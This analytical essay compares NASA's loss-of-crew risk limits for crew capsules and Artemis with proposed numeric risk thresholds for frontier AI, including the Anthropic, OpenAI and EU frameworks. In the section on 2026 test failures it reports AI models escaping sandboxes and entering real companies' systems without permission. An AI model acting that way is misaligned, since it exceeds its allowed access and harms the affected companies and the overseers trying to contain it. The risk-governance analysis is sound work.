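Including operations such as inspections in the risk calculation lowers the crew's actual risk only if NASA carries them out as the calculation assumes. If the station's cameras failed halfway through a mission, the calculation could no longer count later inspections. Shortening a mission reduces the crew's exposure to debris without relying on anyone finding damage, though it can increase the number of launches needed each year.

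NASA planned to use a waiver if a capsule missed the 1 in 270 loss-of-crew target. It has already given Crew Dragon a waiver for a different requirement, that crews be able to control a vehicle manually, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*. An exception is easier to defend when there is other evidence that the vehicle is safe, and SpaceX had by then flown the cargo version of Dragon for years. The inspector general thinks SpaceX could ask for a similar waiver for its lunar lander, a version of Starship, which will have no such record.

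Refusing to fly avoids the risk, but it can be the wrong decision if the risk estimate is bad. The newsletter 1517 quotes John Young, who commanded Apollo 16 in 1972. While training for the flight, he learned of a formal analysis that put the chance of survival on future Moon missions as low as 20 per cent. Young suspected that NASA cancelled the last three planned landings because it feared losing a crew. Both remaining crews came home. If the chance of survival had been 20 per cent per mission, the chance of both returning would have been only 4 per cent.

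### What the loss-of-crew figure is for

Officials have disagreed about how to respond partly because they disagree about what the LOC figure is for. GAO wanted it to express a clear tolerance for risk, citing federal standards under which managers should define tolerances in specific and measurable terms.

The manager of the Commercial Crew Program repeatedly told GAO that LOC works best as a design tool. It helps engineers find the largest contributors to risk and compare ways of reducing them. Mike Hawes, who managed Orion at Lockheed Martin, told Werner and Zak, "a little sarcastically", that such figures were like a car's check-engine light.

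The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned in its 2018 report, as it had in 2017, against treating LOC as an absolute measure of the actual risk during operations. The estimates are so uncertain that a small difference on either side of the limit means little.

Bill Gerstenmaier, who led NASA's human spaceflight programmes, raised a problem with incentives, saying that a design change could improve the risk estimate while adding complexity, according to SpaceNews. Suppose a movable cover over part of a capsule reduces the MMOD risk by 0.10 percentage points, and analysts put the chance that it jams and kills the crew at 0.02 per cent when it is really 0.15 per cent. The estimated risk falls by 0.08 points, but the true risk rises by 0.05. A company under pressure to meet a limit has a reason to make such changes, and the calculation will not show the mistake. Gerstenmaier had no better method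 to offer and asked people to be careful with the numbers.

In March 2026, John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team for Artemis II, said of LOC assessments, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean" (Wall, 2026, *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*). He noted that MMOD is the biggest risk in NASA's models, whereas the last two disasters began during launch.

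But both disasters happened to the shuttle, which lacked the capsules' escape systems and did not sit on top of the rocket as they do. The shuttle's record is therefore a poor guide to how much of the capsules' risk comes from launch.

These views conflict less than they appear to. The clear tolerance GAO argues for requires officials to agree on the debris model, how to treat inspections and what happens after a breach, but it does not require an exact risk estimate. According to GAO, NASA's 2011 memo set the trigger for a termination review at 1 in 150. A breach would therefore not have ended the programme automatically, and officials would have had time to examine the uncertainty before deciding. Werner and Zak write that NASA would cancel the programme if the risk were above 1 in 270, which does not match GAO's account.

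The panel's warning and Gerstenmaier's concern are reasons not to pass or fail a vehicle automatically when its risk is close to the limit. They are weaker objections to a limit that triggers a review, if officials can also stop a vehicle that meets the limit.

### Crew-loss limits for Artemis

NASA's Moon programme, Artemis, has much looser limits. The limit for the first two landings is 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission, from launch to splashdown, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026). If lunar operations use their full allowance, the rest of the mission has

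1/30 − 1/40 = 1/120

A limit of 1 in 30 allows nine times the risk of 1 in 270. Wall describes these figures as estimates of the risk, but 1517 quotes the inspector general calling them thresholds, so the calculated risk could be higher or lower.

For comparison, the inspector general's report gives the contractor's loss-of-crew limit for a 210-day commercial crew mission as 1 in 200, not counting NASA's in-flight measures. It puts the risk on the Apollo missions at 1 in 10.

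NASA fits its loss-of-crew (LOC) limits to the mission. Its original requirements for commercial crew vehicles, quoted in 1517, made LOC limits "specific to the NASA Design Reference Mission", the standard mission against which NASA judges a vehicle. Those requirements set limits of 1 in 1,000 for ascent and 1 in 1,000 for entry, which the 2015 edition replaced with a combined limit of 1 in 500.

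By 2015 NASA's LOC figure for deep-space missions with Orion was 1 in 75. Subtracting the full allowances for launch and landing leaves about 1 in 108 for the time in space. Werner and Zak report that the safety panel had pressed NASA for months to share its assessment, and was upset that the new vehicles would not be significantly safer than the shuttle. A NASA safety expert replied that Orion itself was no more dangerous: "It is what we are asking the crew to do."

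This answer is reasonable but incomplete. A crew near the Moon is days from home, and a lunar landing adds dangers that a station mission does not have. Spaceflight Now reports that slopes near the lunar south pole can reach 20 degrees, while NASA requires the landers to tolerate slopes of 8 degrees. On SpaceX's lander, an elevator is the only way back to the cabin, which is about 35 metres above the ground. These dangers come from the destination and the lander's design, so engineers can reduce some and mission planners can avoid others by choosing a different landing site.

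Lunar missions also lack one of the main ways NASA closed the gap for station capsules. If inspectors find fatal damage to a docked capsule, its crew can wait for another. NASA has no way to rescue a crew stranded on or near the Moon, and chose not to require one, according to SpacePolicyOnline. Finding damage there helps only if the astronauts can repair it or work around it.

For Artemis II, the first crewed flight of the programme, NASA declined to publish an estimate. "I wouldn't actually put a number on it," said Lori Glaze, a senior NASA official, after the readiness review in March 2026. Honeycutt said that new rockets had succeeded on about half of their first flights, and that a programme launching regularly might expect about one failure in 50 on its second or third. He placed Artemis II between the two. This range and the inspector general's 1 in 30 measure different things, though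 Wall considers them consistent. Honeycutt was speaking of missions that don't go as planned, and an escape system can save the crew from many failed launches. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* records that the mission launched on 1 April.

NASA has also changed a mission after a safety warning. In February 2026 the safety panel warned of a high risk for Artemis III, then planned as the first landing (SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III*). On 27 February administrator Jared Isaacman turned it into the test flight in Earth orbit and moved the first landing to Artemis IV. He announced the change before the inspector general published the lander report, so the report's publication can't have prompted it (The Journal of Space Commerce). The test flight gives NASA a chance to find faults close to Earth, whether or not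 it changes the calculated LOC.

### Whether missing a limit means the mission is too dangerous

One could object that a limit can still be useful when nobody can meet it. If no vehicle can make a mission safe enough, astronauts should not fly it, and the danger does not become acceptable because engineers have tried everything to reduce it.

If the limit represents the greatest risk that the mission's benefits can justify, officials should not relax it simply because no vehicle can meet it. Doing so would mean deciding how many deaths to accept based on the available technology rather than the mission's benefits. Unattainability alone doesn't justify relaxing the limit, because officials could cancel the mission instead.

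NASA took its loss-of-crew target of 1 in 270 from Constellation, which had settled on it as the best it could do, and did not derive it from the value of a station mission. A capsule that misses the target is less safe than designers had hoped to make Constellation's vehicle. That is a good reason to look for improvements, but it does not show that the mission is not worth the risk. Exceeding the threshold of 1 in 150 would be better evidence of that, because NASA defines a threshold as the greatest risk it will tolerate.

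While the station needed American astronauts, grounding both capsules would have meant buying more seats on Soyuz. Werner and Zak write that the new capsules have more protection against meteoroids and better heat shields than Soyuz. An astronaut kept off a capsule because of its MMOD risk could therefore have flown in a vehicle with weaker protection against the same particles, though Soyuz's long flight record might have outweighed that disadvantage.

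NASA could also have left the station without American astronauts. Officials would have had to weigh a calculated 1 in 200 risk of losing the crew against the value of the research and the station's continued operation, and an LOC calculation does not measure that value.

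## What the case does and does not show about numeric limits on AI risk

The history of the capsules suggests that no artificial intelligence (AI) developer can meet a fixed limit on total risk if too much of that risk comes from the AI system's surroundings, just as enough debris could make a loss-of-crew limit impossible to meet. These surroundings include how many people want to misuse the system and how well society can defend itself.

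The lesson is an inference from the debris case, because the closest published comparisons between NASA and AI make other points. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the dangers of AI smarter than humans. In its *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former ExxonMobil risk engineer compares NASA's 1 in 270 with estimates of AI risk and argues that astronauts know the danger and accept it, while AI companies take risks on behalf of everyone. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the Challenger disaster.

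### Which risks a developer controls

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that risk depends on what a model can do, but also on how many malicious people want to use it, how capable they are, and how well society has prepared. The table sorts the main factors by who controls them and gives the nearest counterpart for a capsule.

| Factor in AI risk | Who controls it | Nearest counterpart for a capsule |
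|---|---|---|
| Behaviour the model learns in training | Developer | Reliability of the thrusters |
| Safeguards, such as refusals and monitoring | Developer | Debris shielding |
| Who can use the model, and for what | Developer | Length of the mission |
| Whether attackers get past the safeguards | Developer and attackers | Whether a particle gets through the shield |
| Number and resources of attackers | Mostly the surroundings | Debris flux |
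| Capabilities and safeguards of rival models | Rival developers | Another country's weapons test |
| Society's defences | Governments, companies and the public | Rescue by another operator |

The mixed case, in which attackers try to defeat a developer's safeguards, matters most for the proposed lesson. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it expects to keep meeting its standard for preventing its models from helping with known chemical and biological weapons, but that it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

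A developer can still reduce a mixed risk. Suppose attackers make two serious attempts a year to misuse a model, the safeguards fail against 1 attempt in 100, and society fails to stop 1 in 50 of the attacks that get through. The expected number of disasters is

2 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0004 a year, or about 1 in 2,500

If the developer improves the safeguards so that they fail against 1 attempt in 1,000, the risk falls to about 1 in 25,000, even though the number of attackers stays the same. Shielding a capsule likewise lowers the risk to its crew without reducing the amount of debris in orbit.

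In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI carries "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He argues that the risk depends on how developers train and test their models and on how societies govern them. He has an obvious interest in concluding that careful companies can build AI safely, but his narrower claim, that developers control many of the factors that affect the risk, fits the table.

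### The test failures of 2026

Calling a risk environmental can excuse a failure that a developer could have prevented. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyberattack tasks in order to measure their abilities.

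Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and entered real companies' systems without permission. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that the incidents happened during misconfigured evaluations.

The intrusion was a hazard in Hugging Face's external environment, but for OpenAI it was an operational failure. OpenAI had chosen the models, weakened their refusals and built the sandbox, the closed computing system meant to contain them.

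OpenAI's later changes support this reading, because the company could not have made them if the risk had come only from its surroundings. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI says it now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. It isolates them inside virtual machines, has its strongest models try to break out, and monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

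The cause of the Soyuz coolant leak was disputed, which raised the same classification problem. If a limit counted only the risk a developer causes, a company would benefit from blaming its failures on outside causes. Someone outside the company should therefore classify each incident, based on who could have prevented it rather than where the damage occurred.

### How AI developers and regulators set limits

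Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that AI companies adopt risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries already have them. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

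In 2024 AI companies were setting capability thresholds instead of numeric limits on risk. These thresholds describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them, such as giving useful help with making a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues recommended choosing an acceptable level of risk, working out which capabilities would raise the risk above it, and then relying mainly on those capabilities when deciding whether to release a model. They wanted risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them, because the estimates were too unreliable.

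The European Union has since included part of this idea in its voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which helps developers comply with the AI Act. Markus Anderljung, one of the three researchers, was a vice-chair of a group that drafted it. Companies that sign the code commit to defining criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to proceed.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the criteria must be measurable, based on model capabilities and fixed in advance, but each company chooses how much risk to accept. A company therefore can't loosen its limit just before a release, but two companies can comply while accepting very different risks. GAO objected to a similar inconsistency at NASA, where the acceptable risk depended on which official presented the analysis.

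OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's approach to capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI has a separate document for the European rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

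The check on overall risk in effect limits added risk, but without a number. The clause may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. By November the company had paused some internal training and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A company can therefore slow down without a numeric limit on risk, though outsiders can't tell how much risk it would have accepted.

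### Why Anthropic dropped its unilateral limit

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability to keep risk acceptable, and committed the company to pausing development if it lacked them. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Part of an executive's reasoning, quoted by Semafor, was that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

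Anthropic's argument resembles the lesson from debris, but Anthropic objects to its old limit because meeting it could do harm, not because meeting it was impossible. The old policy limited the absolute risk from Anthropic's own models, whatever other companies did, and Anthropic could always have met that limit by not training or releasing a model. It now argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

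Whether a pause by Anthropic would do harm depends on how much safety research the company would stop doing and how much its models push rivals to speed up. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

The current version, in force since July 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research:

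- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good.

The promises don't cover a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which is where competition puts the most pressure on safety. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to it.

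If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other companies' models already pose, it must explain the comparison in its risk report. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must also approve the report. The company also promises to admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. These rules make a weak excuse easier to spot, but they don't set a maximum level of risk.

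Anthropic states its main risk claims in words rather than numbers. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) rates the expected harm from its models' known misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the company intended) as "low" and calls severe undetected misalignment "very unlikely". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in use that July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

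Anthropic does use a numeric threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress, to decide when AI is dramatically speeding up AI research. The company admits that this threshold has been hard to define. In July it decided that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow overall progress by as much.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, quotes a filing in which the company told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, but they show that a numeric capability threshold leaves as much room for interpretation as NASA's limit did when officials disagreed about debris models and inspections.

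### Total risk and added risk

Suppose the chance of an AI-related catastrophe is 1 in 5,000 a year before a new developer releases anything. If a regulator limits the total risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, every developer fails, even one whose model adds no risk. If the regulator instead limits the risk each developer adds to 1 in 20,000 a year, a careful developer can pass.

But if ten developers each use their full allowance, together they add a risk of 1 in 2,000. The totals in the table are simple sums, which is accurate enough when the risks are this small.

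| Situation | Added risk per year | Total risk per year | Limit on total, 1 in 10,000 | Limit on each developer's addition, 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | None | 1 in 5,000 | Exceeded | Met |
| One developer at its limit | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | Exceeded | Met |
| Ten developers at their limits | 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 1,430 | Exceeded | Met by each |
| Ten developers sharing one allowance | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | Exceeded | Met by each |

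If ten developers each reach their limit, the total risk is three and a half times the background, even though nobody has broken the rule. A shared allowance prevents this by limiting the ten to an average of 1 in 200,000 each. Someone then has to divide the allowance and decide what happens when an eleventh developer arrives.

The choice of baseline can hide an increase in risk entirely. Suppose two companies build equally capable models, and either model alone would raise the annual risk from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,500. Anyone who wants to misuse such a model needs only one, so the second adds no further risk. Each company can then argue that its model adds nothing because the other's is available anyway. Together they have added 1 in 5,000, four times the individual limit. To catch this, a regulator would have to compare the risk with what it would be if neither model existed.

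NASA's limits have no equivalent of the 1 in 5,000 background risk. An astronaut who stays on the ground faces no danger from orbital debris, so the mission accounts for the entire loss-of-crew probability.

The closest AI equivalent would be a limit on the harm that occurs through a developer's own model, including misuse by attackers but excluding harm that would have happened without the model. A developer could meet such a limit by improving safeguards, restricting access or, as a last resort, withholding the model. Koessler and colleagues' example of a threshold also limits added risk, specifically how much an AI system may increase the likelihood of damage from cybercrime.

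The debris case therefore gives little reason to expect that every numeric limit on AI risk will be unattainable. A limit becomes unattainable if a regulator holds each developer responsible for the total risk in the world, which NASA never did with Boeing or SpaceX.

### Where the comparison with debris breaks down

Debris is one of the better-measured parts of a loss-of-crew estimate. NASA can check its model against radar data and craters on returned spacecraft, but AI developers have no comparable count of attackers or dangerous behaviour. The engineer writing for MIRI contrasts the decades of failure records in other industries with the benchmarks, or standard tests, that AI companies rely on.

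*Big Bang, Low Bar* calls this a difference of degree, since engineers had no large trials to draw on before Challenger either. This is fair for spaceflight as a whole, given how far off the early shuttle estimates were. But it also suggests that AI risk is more like hidden design flaws, such as those in Starliner's propulsion system, than like debris.

The formula for debris impacts also assumes that one hit does not affect the chance of another. Where particles hit does not depend on where the protection is weak, so a badly protected panel that makes up 1 per cent of a surface receives roughly 1 per cent of the hits. An attacker who finds an equally small gap in an AI model's safeguards can use it every time and tell others about it. The share of attempts that succeed could then rise from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent without any change to the model.

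AI developers also help create their own environment. A company that builds a crew capsule adds very little to the debris flux, but each AI developer's models are part of every other developer's environment. If ten developers each treat the other nine as an outside force, nobody takes responsibility for a risk that the ten control together. In this respect they are more like governments that test anti-satellite weapons than like Boeing and SpaceX. Anthropic concludes that the best solution would probably be for third parties to judge all the leading developers' safety arguments.

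The two cases also differ in consent. Astronauts are trained volunteers who know the danger, and even for them, NASA asked the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, for an ethics framework for long missions on which NASA's health standards "cannot be fully met". The public has not agreed to the risks of AI and can't opt out of them. Space law already distinguishes between crews and the public. US rules for commercial launches limit the chance of killing or seriously injuring any one member of the public to one in a million per launch, while NASA allows a crew a risk of 1 in 270, which is about 3,700 times higher.

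The number of people at risk also matters. If losing a capsule killed four astronauts, a 1 in 270 risk of losing it would mean about 0.015 expected deaths per mission. The same probability of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people on Earth would mean about 30 million expected deaths.

A numeric limit on a danger of that size has one precedent. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. That is less than a thousandth of NASA's 1 in 270. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* calculates that even this limit came to about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive. The physicists could at least calculate whether the reaction was possible, which nobody can yet do for the worst outcomes of AI.

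### The case for numeric limits and the case against

A numeric limit makes a developer state how much risk it is willing to impose on others. The engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk that remains after its safeguards. Words such as "low" are no substitute for such an estimate, because one reader may take "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000.

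Koessler and colleagues add that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. They say it also lets regulators compare different dangers on one scale and leaves companies free to choose their own safety measures. NASA's safety panel wanted numbers for a similar reason. In a 2011 presentation, NASA quoted the panel's advice that a risk-based approach works only if everyone shares an understanding of "sufficiently safe".

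The shielding that Boeing and SpaceX added is some evidence that a limit can make a system safer even while developers struggle to meet it.

The main argument against numeric limits for AI is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. An AI model has so many uses that analysts can't list every route to harm, and a strict limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also note that somebody has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, and they consider regulators the most legitimate choice. The incentive to underestimate risk is probably stronger in AI than in spaceflight, because an AI developer often writes its own assessment, whereas NASA buys the flights and can challenge the companies' figures.

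These objections apply most strongly to a rule that automatically lets a developer proceed when its risk estimate falls below the limit. Suppose a developer's best estimate of its added risk is 1 in 25,000, but the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate meets a limit of 1 in 20,000, yet the true risk could be as high as 1 in 2,500.

A regulator could instead require the pessimistic end of the range to meet the limit. The best estimate would then have to be 1 in 200,000 or lower, unless the developer found evidence that narrowed the range. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that high-stakes industries often impose a similar burden of proof, requiring positive evidence that risks stay below acceptable thresholds. NASA's test is more lenient because it applies to the mean risk. That may be reasonable for four volunteers, but it is much harder to defend for people who never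 agreed to the risk.
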